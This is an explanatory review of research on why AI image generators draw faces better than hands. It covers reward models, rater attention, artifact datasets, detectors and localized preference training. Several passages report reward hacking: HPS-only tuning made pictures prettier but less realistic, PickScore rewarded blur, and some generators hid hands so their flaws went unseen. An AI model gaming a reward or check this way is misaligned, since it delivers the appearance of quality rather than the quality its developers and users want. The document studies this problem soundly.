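Using HPS alone as the reward made the large model's pictures prettier but less realistic, which is close to a textbook case of reward hacking. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism well above its starting level but lost about 70% of the aesthetic gain. The small model became more realistic even with HPS alone. Adding ArtifactReward increased its realism further but lost about 28% of its aesthetic gain. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic scores to less exaggerated color.

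These grades don't show that hands improved. Vision-language models have been poor judges of anatomy, and here one supplied the reward and another graded the results. The published example of the tuned question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, but not bodies. Much of the gain in realism could come from less garish color and fewer fused objects.

### Blur and stretched bodies

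Altering one picture in a controlled way avoids the problem of comparing separate generations. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Mingyang Xu (2026) did this with 210 photographs of real faces and four scorers: LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. Xu changed the lightness of the skin, the lightness of everything else, the hue of the whole picture and its sharpness, then compared each altered version's score with the original's.

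LAION-Aesthetics gave lower scores to all four kinds of change and penalized blur about six times as much as a change in skin lightness. ImageReward also penalized blur but slightly rewarded changes in hue. PickScore penalized changes in lightness and hue but gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs. Xu calls this a mild sign of reward hacking, because a generator could raise its PickScore by making pictures blurrier.

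Blurring a portrait hides pores and wrinkles, which might make the face look younger or more attractive. That would link the result to PickScore's attractiveness bias, but Xu didn't test this explanation.

HPSv2 didn't penalize any of the four changes. Xu calls the effect of skin lightness on its score negligible, but blur raised the score by about 0.013. The other scorers' scores changed far more, but HPS scores cover a very narrow range. In Mannering and colleagues' ReNO test, the HPSv2.1 scores of PixArt-α's pictures had a standard deviation of 0.009 before optimization. If Xu's figures are raw scores, as their size suggests, a rise of 0.013 may be a fairly large reward for blur.

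The audit also stretched or squeezed the torsos of 54 generated people by up to 20%. LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore and ImageReward all gave the distorted versions lower scores. Scores fell as the distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) and were almost unrelated to measured body width. Reward models can therefore penalize some distortions of the body, at least when they affect something as large as a torso, but Xu didn't test distorted hands.

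Xu also found a reason to be cautious about experiments on synthetic faces. LAION-Aesthetics appeared to favor darker skin on 54 generated faces, but on the 210 photographs the effect was much smaller and in the opposite direction. The same could happen with attractiveness, so HPSv3's correlation of 0.35 on unedited photographs is probably a better guide than the 0.52 from edited ones.

### An attractive face can still be wrong

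One pair of portraits shows how a reward for attractiveness can favor a less accurate image. Mannering and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, for an attractive face. The result had misshapen irises, unnatural teeth and overly smooth skin. They then blurred this picture and had GPT-Image-2, a 2026 model, restore it as an unattractive face. The restored picture had no obvious artifacts. The reward models ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the Stable Diffusion picture higher.

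This is one example, made to illustrate the problem. The errors were in the eyes and mouth, where people look first, but the four scorers still gave higher scores for an attractive face than for a correct one.

Raters give weight to faces partly because they prefer attractive people, but few are likely to choose a picture for its beautiful hands. The difference between how much they value correct faces and correct hands could therefore be smaller than the total weight they give to faces suggests.

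Rewarding attractiveness probably fixes some errors, since a face with badly mismatched eyes rarely looks attractive. Mannering and colleagues saw fewer artifacts in some faces after tuning, along with the changes in age, gender and attractiveness. But once a face looks attractive despite a misshapen iris, rewarding attractiveness does little to correct the iris. It does even less to correct a sixth finger, which hardly affects how attractive the face looks.

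## Did faces improve first because of raters, or because they are easier to learn?

If raters give faces more weight than hands, preference-based training should correct faces first. Image models did get good at faces before hands, but that could have happened without raters. Faces may be easier to draw, or the training pictures may contain more and better examples of them.

### Why hands may be harder to learn

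In early 2023, PetaPixel relayed an explanation from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. A spokesperson said that people in the training pictures show their hands less clearly than their faces, and that the hands are usually much smaller.

Two academics quoted in the same article instead blamed the shape of hands. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, said the models had learned about palms, fingers and nails but not the three-dimensional hand they belong to. Amelia Winger-Bearskin of the University of Florida pointed out that hands in pictures are usually holding something. A model may learn to draw half a thumb from a training picture in which fabric hides the rest.

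Faces vary less in layout than hands do. The eyes sit above the nose and the nose above the mouth, and the face is usually turned toward the camera. Even if each finger could only be straight or bent, a hand could take 32 shapes (2⁵), and it can also turn around, overlap the other hand or grip an object.

Compression is another possible cause. Stable Diffusion works on a grid with four numbers for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. An encoder shrinks the picture to this grid, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into a picture. A hand 50 pixels across covers about six blocks in each direction, which leaves roughly one block for the width of each finger. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 keep 16 numbers per block, so they lose less fine detail.

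Faces themselves provide some evidence for the size explanation. In *FaceScore*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) made pairs of good and bad faces by having a diffusion model repaint the faces in real photographs. Small faces became distorted more easily, so they set the repainting strength to 0.4 for faces that filled more than a tenth of the picture and to 0.1 for faces that filled between 0.4% and 1%, and they discarded anything smaller. In a 512-pixel picture, a face at the 0.4% cutoff is about 32 pixels across, or four blocks. Faces seem to lose much of their advantage when they are as small as hands usually are.

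In *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) had three annotators outline the distorted body parts in 4,700 generated pictures. Most of the distorted areas were small. That fits the size explanation too, but because hands are small, they would produce the same result if they went wrong for any other reason.

Small size can't fully explain the errors in hands, since a generated hand in close-up can also have six fingers. Compression might smear a distant hand, but it wouldn't add a sharp extra finger to a near one. Hobbyists using older generators added close-up crops of hands to the training pictures and got good faces but still no flawless hands. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that hands are harder to learn than faces even when they are large.

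In one of the five benchmarks that *ArtifactLens* compares, 21.1% of images have a missing ear and 23.7% have a missing hand. Ears don't bend or grip, so complicated movement can't explain the missing ears. Their small size might, but so might raters, who probably don't look at ears much.

### Convincing faces without raters

StyleGAN, which Nvidia researchers introduced in December 2018, is good evidence against a purely rater-based explanation. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make pictures that a second network, trained alongside it, cannot distinguish from real photographs. No raters compared its pictures during training, yet it produced portraits that many people took for photographs. By the early 2020s, people in experiments could barely tell its successor's faces from real ones. Preference-based training of text-to-image models did not become common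 until 2023.

StyleGAN learned to draw faces well without preference labels, but it had an easier job than a general image model. It was trained on 70,000 portraits, cropped and aligned so that the eyes and mouth were always in about the same place. A general model also has to draw small faces, faces in profile and faces in crowds. The errors that revealed StyleGAN's portraits as fake were often in the earrings or the background, which varied much more than the faces did.

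Human interest in faces also affected the results before anyone rated a picture. The researchers chose to collect 70,000 portraits rather than pictures of hands. The first Stable Diffusion models weren't trained on preference pairs, but they finished training on pictures that an automatic scorer, trained on human ratings, had selected as attractive. A model can therefore reflect people's taste before preference-based training starts.

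### Bad faces in general models

General image models still had trouble with faces, though. Liao and colleagues gave about 1,000 prompts involving people to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the larger SDXL and Realistic Vision 5.1, a community-made variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Five annotators ranked the three pictures for each prompt by their faces alone, putting correctness before beauty. For 90% of the pictures, at least three of the five annotators gave the same rank.

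Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last 76% of the time. Realistic Vision came first 51% of the time and SDXL 44%. These rankings don't measure how often faces had errors, but Liao and colleagues considered even Realistic Vision's faces not good enough and found small faces especially likely to be vague or distorted. Realistic Vision ranked higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5 despite having the same basic design, so much of the problem with Stable Diffusion 1.5's faces must have come from its training data rather than from a fixed limit on what a network of that size could draw.

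Existing scorers often disagreed with annotators about these faces. Liao and colleagues compared them on pairs of pictures and found that ImageReward agreed with the annotators 60% of the time, an aesthetic scorer 67% and HPS 75%.

HPS may have reached 75% by doing little more than recognizing the weakest of the three models. In the annotators' rankings, Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost about 86% of its comparisons with the other two. A scorer that always ranked it last and guessed between the others would agree with the annotators about 74% of the time without using any information about faces.

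Liao and colleagues trained a scorer, FaceScore, by fine-tuning ImageReward on 46,000 pairs of original and repainted faces. It reached 81%, but only 61% when they trained it on whole pictures instead of cropped faces, barely better than the original ImageReward. So reward models can overlook faces, not only hands, if the faces take up too little of the picture.

FaceScore can also be used to compare SDXL's faces before and after ordinary preference-based training. Liao and colleagues tested one version tuned with Diffusion-DPO on general preferences and another they had tuned themselves on about 20,000 pictures ranked by FaceScore. The table gives the average scores (higher is better).

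| Version of SDXL | FaceScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary DPO | 2.60 | 1.03 |
| DPO aimed at faces | 4.08 | 0.91 |

Ordinary DPO improved the whole picture more than the face-trained model did, but it achieved only about a fifth of that model's gain in faces. This is surprisingly small if raters' interest in faces is the main reason faces improved. The comparison is biased toward the face-trained model, because FaceScore both chose its training pairs and graded the results. FaceScore also tends to reward large faces seen from the front, and the face-trained model drew more of them. But five human annotators also preferred its faces to those from ordinary DPO, so the improvement was real.

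Pretraining may have done more for faces than ordinary preference-based training did. In a separate comparison of 13 models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.75 on FaceScore and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 2.34. Stable Diffusion 2.1 came out in December 2022, months before the Pick-a-Pic dataset. The 1.59-point gain from version 1.5 to 2.1 is about four times the 0.39 that ordinary DPO added to SDXL, although the prompts were different and a point may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

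### Faults by body part

*Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) has the most useful counts for comparing faces with hands. Its Human Artifact Dataset contains 37,554 pictures of people from four generators. Annotators drew a box around every badly drawn face, torso, arm, hand, leg or foot, and separately marked people with extra or missing parts. They were looking for faults, so they were much less likely than preference raters to skip the hands.

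The table shows how many badly drawn parts they marked in the validation set, the 4,180 pictures held back for testing.

| Generator | Faces | Hands | Feet | Bad hands per bad face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 145 | 228 | 42 | 1.6 |
| SDXL | 238 | 3,493 | 672 | 15 |
| DALL·E 3 | 7 | 563 | 27 | 80 |
| Midjourney | 4 | 586 | 51 | 147 |

These counts can't be read as error rates, because the dataset contains a different number of pictures from each generator and doesn't record how many good hands were visible. The ratios in the last column avoid the first problem but not the second.

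DALL·E 2, released in 2022, is the oldest of the four models. It produced 1.6 bad hands per bad face, and since people have two hands and one face, it drew faces about as badly as hands. This is evidence against the idea that any image model will learn faces first. In DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, bad faces had almost disappeared while bad hands were still common, so faces did improve more than hands at some point.

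OpenAI and Midjourney have published little about how they used ratings, so it's hard to tell whether raters were the reason faces improved first. The training data could also be responsible. OpenAI took steps to stop DALL·E 2 from reproducing real people's faces, which may have made all its faces worse. Liao and colleagues suggest that safety filters can cause bad faces in image models generally by leaving them with fewer pictures of people to learn from.

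Wang, Zhang and Zhang used the dataset to train a detector that finds and labels faulty body parts. They also tested whether HPS v2 and ImageReward gave lower scores to pictures with such faults, and both did worse than chance. The pictures came from different prompts, so the faulty ones may have scored higher for some other reason, such as showing people more prominently.

The detector found fewer faults in pictures from newer models, averaging 10 detections per picture for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 8.5 for SDXL and 0.45 for FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model. Many of these detections had low confidence and may not be real faults, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

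Wang, Zhang and Zhang then used the detector to fine-tune SDXL. They ran it on newly generated pictures and added phrases such as "weird hand" to the captions of those with the matching fault. When generating pictures with the tuned model, they steered it away from those phrases. Fifteen raters compared 200 pairs of pictures from the original and tuned models and picked the one with fewer or milder faults in the people shown. They favored the tuned model 55% of the time and the original 39%, and judged the rest about equal. This is a modest improvement, and the published result doesn't separate hands from faces.

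### From jokes to five fingers

By January 2023, AI-generated hands were a common joke online. PetaPixel had reported on realistic AI-generated party pictures in which one girl used eight fingers to hold a camera. When its staff asked Stable Diffusion and DALL·E for two clasped hands, the hands came out badly deformed.

In mid-March, Midjourney released version 5, and reviewers highlighted its five-fingered hands. Despite the timing, ridicule probably wasn't the main cause. Midjourney said it had been working on the model for five months, so the project started well before the party pictures spread. Ridicule could still have affected the final choices. The 586 bad hands in the Human Artifact Dataset show that the problem wasn't fixed for good.

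Ridicule still differs from a preference label because only one person has to notice the fault, and that person can point it out to everyone else. At the invented notice rate of 30% from the earlier example, a single rater misses a bad hand 70% of the time. If ten people see the picture independently, the chance that at least one notices is 97%. Public jokes could therefore draw developers' attention to faults that barely show up in preference data.

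Researchers paid more attention afterward. All five benchmarks of faulty bodies in *ArtifactLens* came out between February 2024 and September 2025. Some developers now check hands explicitly. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which describes a model for generating and editing images, includes a scoring rubric with separate items for eyes and hands. One requires each visible hand to have exactly five distinct fingers.

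It's less clear whether ordinary raters started looking at hands more. The early preference datasets didn't record what raters noticed, so they can't show whether raters noticed hands more often after the jokes about them than before.

### Error rates in recent models

*MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of human labels. Annotators checked about 340,000 generated pictures of all kinds of subjects for physical faults. They found faults in 37.0% of pictures from FLUX.1-dev, 42.1% from Midjourney v6, 58.5% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 60.4% from Stable Diffusion 3. Abnormal human anatomy was the most common problem, appearing in about 62% of the faulty pictures.

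These rates depend heavily on the prompts. Li, Shi and colleagues tested FLUX.1-dev on 500 prompts designed to be hard, with specific gestures, people touching objects and full-body poses. Human raters found anatomical errors in 45.2% of the pictures. On 1,250 descriptions of scenes such as dance, drama and acrobatics, an automatic judge found errors in 22.3%. The judge had instructions to ignore minor faults, so the true rate is probably higher.

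Automatic detectors can also change which model looks best. Ma, Cao and colleagues used a detector to test four models on prompts about people, and only Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced more undistorted pictures than distorted ones. FLUX.1-dev did worse, but *MagicMirror* ranked the two models in the opposite order. An expert who checked a sample agreed with the detector only about 80% of the time, so the human labels are probably more reliable.

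*When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that complicated pictures of people are still difficult for image models. The researchers generated 600 pictures with Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX from prompts with several people or objects interacting. Participants spent about a minute on each picture, and most saw no defect in 136 of the roughly 300 pictures of objects and scenes (45%), but in only 18 of the roughly 300 pictures of people and hands (6%). Some of this gap may arise because viewers know what a hand should look like better than they know the inside of a machine.

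The best 2026 models probably do better than this. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated pictures from 18 models from 1 to 10. For quality, GPT Image 2 averaged 9.48 and Google's Nano Banana 2.0 averaged 8.87, compared with 5.20 for GPT Image 1 and 4.48 for FLUX 2 Max. *MagicMirror* had described even GPT Image 1 as having significant artifacts, so GPT Image 2 is a large improvement. But the quality scores cover the whole picture, and nobody seems to have published separate error rates for faces and hands in the newest models.

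Hands still seem to be the main weak point. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether vision-language models understand visible faults, collected examples from recent generators and reports that the faults were most often in hands and limbs.

### A before-and-after test

Researchers can settle the question by generating pictures from the same prompts with one model before and after preference-based training, and counting faulty faces and hands separately. Most of the gap between faces and hands should appear during that training if raters are the main reason faces are better, and before it if faces are easier to learn.

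Annotators would need to see enlarged crops of every visible face and hand, or they might miss the same faults that raters miss. Comparing odds would also be better than comparing percentages. Halving the odds of an error lowers a 20% error rate to 11% and an 80% error rate to 67%, so equal progress on faces and hands could look unequal in percentage points.

Existing studies have done parts of this test. Liao and colleagues measured SDXL's faces before and after ordinary DPO, but not its hands. Li, Shi and colleagues found that training on ordinary ranked pairs left FLUX.1-dev's rate of anatomical errors almost unchanged, but they counted faulty pictures instead of faulty parts. A picture would still have counted as faulty if training had corrected the face but left a bad hand.

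The full test wouldn't be very expensive, because SDXL and a version tuned with Diffusion-DPO are both public. Detecting a fall in hand errors from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 visible hands from each version, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. If the gap between faces and hands already existed before preference-based training, human taste could still be a cause, since people also choose the pictures used for pretraining. But preference labels couldn't be the main reason that faces came first in that model.

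## Can raters be asked in a way that catches small errors?

A preference label records a bad hand only if the rater notices it and chooses differently because of it. Rewording the question doesn't help much. In Mannering and colleagues' study, asking about fidelity instead of aesthetics only slightly reduced the advantage of attractive faces. Asking raters to point at whatever is wrong is a bigger change, because they can then record a sixth finger and still prefer the picture.

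### Points on a picture

Liang, He and colleagues built the RichHF-18K dataset on this principle and described it in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (CVPR 2024). They had three people examine each of about 18,000 pictures from Pick-a-Pic, most of them photorealistic. A rater clicks on every spot that looks implausible or doesn't match the prompt, then on the words in the prompt that the picture gets wrong. The rater scores plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality from 1 to 5 last, so that the scores reflect the faults just marked.

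Each click stands for a disk with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height. In a square picture, a hand that fills 1% of the area is about as wide as one disk, so a click can pick out a hand but not a finger. To make a heatmap, the team draws each rater's disks and averages the three maps. A spot gets a value of 1 if all three raters marked it and 1/3 if only one did, so a bad hand still shows up when only one rater notices it. Labels for the words in the prompt are decided by majority vote, so an objection from only one rater is not recorded in the result.

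Only 69 of the 995 test pictures had no implausible spots, so in most Pick-a-Pic pairs the winner probably has visible faults too.

The supplement to *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* gives the definition of an artifact that raters used. For human and animal bodies, it has one entry for distorted or fused faces and body parts, another for missing parts and a third for additional parts, so distorted faces and distorted hands share an entry. Other headings cover distorted objects, garbled text, nonsensical content and blur.

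Raters marked all of these errors, including misshapen eyes and sixth fingers, with the same kind of point, so the data don't show which error they meant. Researchers could use a body-part detector to tell whether a point falls on a face or a hand, but this wouldn't distinguish an extra finger from a bent one.

### What the points did for generation

Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict all of this feedback from a picture and its prompt. On the test set, its plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the raters' averages. The correlation was only 0.01 for PickScore, which learned from ordinary choices in the same collection. The comparison is a bit unfair, because PickScore learned from comparisons between pictures made from the same prompt, while the test mixes prompts. But PickScore had a correlation of 0.35 with the ratings for match with the prompt on the same test,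 so the mixing of prompts probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

On pictures with marked faults, the predicted heatmaps correlated at 0.56 with the real ones. A much simpler network trained on the same marks reached 0.51, so the labels probably contributed more to the result than the model's design. The model was worse at finding mismatches with the prompt. Its heatmaps for these correlated at only 0.21 with the real ones, and it found only about a third of the words raters had marked. Google's summary by He and Li (2024), also titled *Rich human feedback for text-to-image generation*, shows several malformed hands that the model located correctly but gives no accuracy figure for hands.

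The team then used the predictions to filter training pictures for Muse, a Google generator with a different design from Stable Diffusion. Muse made eight pictures for each of 12,564 prompts. The team kept the most plausible of the eight if its predicted score passed a threshold, and fine-tuned Muse on those pictures. Six people compared the original and fine-tuned versions on 100 new prompts, judging only plausibility. They rated the fine-tuned version better in 52% of comparisons, worse in 17% and about the same in 31%.

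That is a clear improvement, but there was no control group. Fine-tuning on pictures chosen for beauty, or at random, might have produced some of it. The result also doesn't measure hands separately. Filtering for plausibility could teach a generator to keep hands out of sight, since a hand in a pocket has no visible faults. When Wang and colleagues tested generators for *MagicMirror*, they found that some tended to hide difficult parts such as hands, and they had to add a check that the requested subject was in the picture.

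The predictions can also guide repairs. Liang and colleagues turned a heatmap into a mask, used Muse to repaint the masked area several times, and kept the version with the highest predicted plausibility. Their only evidence is a set of examples, and the same model both finds the fault and chooses the repair. The examples in the paper and supplement show a baseball, a house, a cat sculpture and a camper, so none tests the method on a human hand.

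### Three minutes per picture

The 27 raters worked about 3,000 hours in total. Three raters looked at each of the 18,000 pictures, so each spent about 200 seconds per picture on average. At the pace of HPDv3's two timed pairs, they could have made between 1.1 and 1.9 million quick comparisons in the same time.

The detailed scores were only moderately consistent. All three raters gave the same score for about 25% of pictures and were within one point of each other for about 85%. Some of this agreement would happen by chance. If each rater independently gave scores of 1 to 5 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, all three would match 8% of the time and be within one point 41% of the time. Liang and colleagues give no similar figure for the points raters marked on the pictures, which matter more for small errors.

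When raters mark different points, someone has to choose how to combine their marks. Suppose three raters work independently, and each marks a malformed hand 60% of the time and wrongly marks a good hand 10% of the time. Counting any mark as a fault would catch 94% of the malformed hands but also flag 27% of the good ones. Requiring two marks would cut the false alarms to 3% but catch only 65% of the malformed hands. Averaging the marks postpones the choice until someone sets the threshold for a repair mask.

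### When detail helps and when it doesn't

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detailed feedback produces better reward models. It used about 5,000 pictures from DALL·E and Stable Diffusion. Nine people had rated each picture from 1 to 4 on how well it would serve a purpose, such as a phone background or a slide.

A coarse reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. The fine-grained models first predicted up to 12 qualities, then combined them in a weighted sum. Eight qualities described the image, including whether it was distorted, and four described how well it matched the prompt. Collins and colleagues got these detailed labels from automatic systems, including a vision-language model called PaLI, rather than from people.

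The coarse model predicted held-out ratings better. It was also cheaper, assuming each extra label costs as much as an overall rating. But when each kind of model picked new pictures and people compared the picks, they preferred the coarse model's picture about as often as the fine-grained model's (25.6% and 24.9% of the time), and were unsure for the rest.

The same people also compared the pictures on each image quality separately. The table shows how long they took to answer and how often they were unsure.

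| Question | Seconds per answer | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 52.7 | 49.5% |
| Distorted | 56.1 | 31.3% |
| Photorealistic | 19.4 | 37.5% |
| Bright | 18.4 | 43.6% |
| Captivating | 20.2 | 62.5% |
| Visually compelling | 16.2 | 63.6% |
| Chaotic | 24.1 | 73.9% |
| Disturbing | 19.2 | 83.2% |
| Funny | 12.8 | 98.6% |

Raters take about 186 seconds to answer all eight detailed questions, three and a half times as long as they take to give an overall preference. The distortion question took the longest but left the fewest raters unsure. People can search an image for a distortion and find it, which they can't do for a quality like "captivating".

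In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues knew exactly which qualities mattered, because they invented a target that depended only on whether PaLI labelled a picture photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model trained on labels for those three qualities did better than one trained only on the target. Adding labels for the other image qualities made little difference, and training only on qualities that didn't affect the target made the model much worse.

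The negative result in the first experiment is weak evidence against asking people about hands. The detailed labels came from a 2022 model that may have missed many distortions, and a weighted sum may be too simple a way to combine the labels. A bigger problem is that the experiment measured success by overall ratings. If a rater overlooks a sixth finger, it doesn't lower the overall rating, so a reward model that detects it doesn't score any better.

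### The form decides what people find

The second experiment also shows the danger of leaving something off the list. VisionReward's checklist has separate questions about faces and hands, but Collins and colleagues used a single question about distortion to cover both. Larger datasets of faults differ even more in what they count.

| Dataset | What annotators record | Hands separate from faces? | Extra parts separate from distorted ones? |
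|---|---|---|---|
| RichHF-18K | points on the picture | only by position | no |
| Human Artifact Dataset | a labeled box | yes | for limbs and other large parts |
| *MagicMirror* | a label for the whole picture | yes | no |

Wang, Zhang and Zhang's Human Artifact Dataset has separate labels for extra and missing hands, but it puts a sixth finger under the label for badly drawn hands. *MagicMirror* also uses one label for both wrong finger counts and impossible joint angles. Its annotators ignored errors in written text, such as a garbled shop sign, but RichHF-18K's raters had to mark them.

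Annotators can record many faults in hands when the form lets them mark those faults. *MagicMirror* has 54,114 labels for deformed hands and 8,581 for deformed faces, and bad hands also far outnumber bad faces in the Human Artifact Dataset. These counts partly reflect how badly the generators drew hands.

*MagicMirror* still left out some errors on purpose. Its guidelines told annotators to mark only the two most obvious problems in most pictures, and to treat a picture as normal if they couldn't identify a problem within three seconds. That limit probably excludes many of the errors that preference raters overlook, since Kamali and colleagues' visitors were still getting better at spotting generated pictures after five seconds. If one person in a picture had more than three faults, annotators could use a general label for abnormal anatomy, which doesn't record hand errors separately. That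 label was used 42,327 times.

### Detectors that need few labels

Detailed human labels would be more affordable if a few hundred were enough to train an automatic detector. *ArtifactLens* describes such a detector, which requires no changes to the underlying vision-language model. The system has a separate component for each kind of fault, such as a deformed hand or a missing leg. The hand component finds the hands, enlarges each one and prompts the model to classify it as faulty or not. The prompt includes ten labeled examples, chosen for their resemblance to the picture being checked. If any component detects a fault, the system flags the picture.

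A language model also rewrites the detector's instructions and keeps the versions that work best. On its own, it tended to tell the detector to report a fault only when confident. The researchers got better results by including prompts that encouraged the detector to report faults even when unsure.

The measure of success was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are really faulty) and recall (the share of faulty pictures that get flagged). Across five benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.56 with a plain question and 0.82 with the full system, which used up to 5,000 labeled pictures per benchmark. With 400, the full system scored 0.74. The best earlier detector, trained on tens of thousands of pictures, scored 0.76.

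These scores are less impressive than they look, because about 68% of the benchmark pictures have an artifact. A detector that flagged every picture would have a precision of 0.68, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.81. The full system's average precision and recall imply that it caught 91% of the faulty pictures but also flagged roughly 60% of the clean ones. With the plain question, Gemini caught 44% of the faulty pictures and flagged about 20% of the clean ones. Much of the gain therefore came from making the model more likely to report a fault. The extra false alarms may be acceptable when choosing pictures for a person to check, but training a generator on them would often penalize good hands.

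When Wang and colleagues trained *MagicMirror*'s detector, correct hands were so rare in their data that the detector could learn to call every hand faulty. They therefore trained it on extra pictures of correct hands.

*SalArt-VQA* tested 20 newer vision-language models on 475 pictures with one obvious fault each and on 356 real photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a fault in 99.4% of the faulty pictures but also in about half of the photographs. GPT-5.4 had no false alarms but caught only 4.6% of the faults. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller model, had the best balance, catching 83% of the faults with false alarms on 7% of the photographs.

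Finding the right fault was harder, and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected, located and described it correctly in only 53% of the faulty pictures. The benchmark also included 119 generated pictures from before an editing model had added a fault to them. When asked where the fault was and what it looked like, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a nonexistent fault at least once for every one of these pictures. Newer models may do better, but detecting nearly every bad picture isn't enough if the feedback then identifies the wrong fault.

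Even when people are asked to look for bad hands, they seem to miss some and don't always agree. For *ArtifactLens*, ten people checked 600 pictures for bad hands. Their majority vote caught 62% of the hands that the benchmarks label as faulty, and 81% of the hands it flagged were labeled faulty. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most over small, blurred or partly hidden hands, stylized pictures and scenes with many hands. Some of the apparent misses may be mistakes in the benchmarks' labels, which also came from people.

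In *SalArt-VQA*, three people found every fault, because the researchers had picked faults that stand out. So asking raters directly gets reliable answers about obvious errors, but even ten people looking only at hands will disagree about subtle errors.

### Flaws that nobody would mind

People who search a picture for faults may report things that ordinary viewers wouldn't care about. This happened with RichHF-18K, where raters marked faces and hands more than necessary and the team repeatedly told them to be less nitpicky. Liang and colleagues think this is partly because people naturally pay more attention to those parts, and partly because the faces and hands in Pick-a-Pic have more faults. The final heatmaps therefore also depend on the researchers' view of how bad a hand has to be before it counts.

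Molodetskikh, Malyshev and colleagues (2026), in *SR-Prominence*, measured how often this kind of over-reporting occurs in a related field, the enlargement of low-resolution photographs. They took 593 artifacts that annotators had marked in a laboratory and showed each to about 30 ordinary viewers. The viewers saw the original beside the enlargement, with the suspect area highlighted, and said whether that area contained a distorted object or texture. For 48% of the artifacts, most viewers said it didn't.

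That is a high rate, given that the viewers knew exactly where to look. But faults from enlargement are often odd textures in grass or water, and it's hard to say what the right texture would be, whereas anyone can count fingers. A rater who misses a sixth finger will probably agree that it's wrong once somebody points it out, and the error matters to anyone who looks at the picture for longer than the rater did.

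Molodetskikh and colleagues suggest grading each artifact by the share of viewers who confirm it, instead of treating all artifacts as equal. For generated pictures, it would help to measure both how many people notice a fault unprompted and how many object to it once it is highlighted. Faults that few notice but many object to would be the errors that preference labels miss but people still want fixed. If few people noticed a fault and few objected to it, developers could safely ignore it. Grading takes many viewers, though, because a result from 30 is accurate only to about 20 percentage points either way, and narrowing that to 10 points takes about 100 viewers.

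## How can training be aimed at small anatomical errors, and what does it cost?

Developers can get labels for small errors without asking anyone to choose between pictures. They can take a picture with a good hand, damage the hand on purpose, and train the generator to prefer the original. The two pictures form a localized preference pair, meaning they differ almost only in one small region. Developers already know which picture is better, so the label doesn't depend on a hurried rater noticing the fault.

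In the earlier example with invented numbers, it took about 4,060 ordinary pairs to show at the 5% significance level that raters prefer good hands. Six pairs are enough if every pair differs in the hand and every label favors the good one, because six coin flips all land the same way only about 3% of the time. A generator needs far more than six such pairs to learn the many ways a hand can go wrong, but it learns something about hands from each one.

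### Building the pairs

Li, Shi and colleagues built pairs like this for a method called ASAP (Alignment via Synthetic Anatomical Preferences). They started with existing pictures of people. A program reduced each person's pose to a stick-figure skeleton, and a vision-language model wrote a detailed caption. A version of FLUX that can follow a given pose then generated a new picture from the skeleton and caption. Annotators threw out the new pictures with implausible anatomy.

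The team damaged each remaining picture in one of two ways. In the first, a program outlined a body part and an inpainting model redrew it, with instructions to make an anatomical error. In the second, the team moved or reconnected points in the skeleton and had FLUX redraw the picture with the same caption. They recorded the type of error and kept a mask marking the damaged region.

This produced about 25,000 candidate pairs. A panel of 11 annotators kept the 10,652 pairs (about 43%) in which the original was sound, the error was easy to identify and the rest of the picture had hardly changed. On SSIM, a similarity measure where 1 means identical, the two pictures in a pair average 0.98 outside the damaged region and 0.53 inside it.

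The method therefore still needs people, but they check for an error that somebody put there, which is easier than spotting one in a few seconds. Annotators discarded any damage they couldn't see, so the dataset leaves out errors too subtle for a careful checker, which limits what a model can learn from it.

### Localized pairs against ordinary ones

Li, Shi and colleagues tested whether the way pairs are built matters by training FLUX.1-dev and SDXL with plain DPO on four kinds of pairs. They used the same prompts, number of pairs and training settings each time. The tuned models generated images for 500 difficult prompts, and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each image had an anatomical error. The table shows the share judged to have one.

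| Training pairs | FLUX.1-dev | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.7% | 87.3% |
| Two separate pictures, ranked | 41.5% | 82.3% |
| Best and worst of a larger group | 37.1% | 80.4% |
| Real picture and a damaged copy | 35.6% | 78.3% |
| Generated picture and a damaged copy | 29.3% | 77.5% |

Training FLUX.1-dev on ordinary ranked pairs barely improved its anatomy, while training on localized pairs reduced the number of faulty pictures by nearly a third. However, the ordinary pairs were ranked by a reward model, and reward models are poor at penalizing artifacts, so human labels might have done somewhat better.

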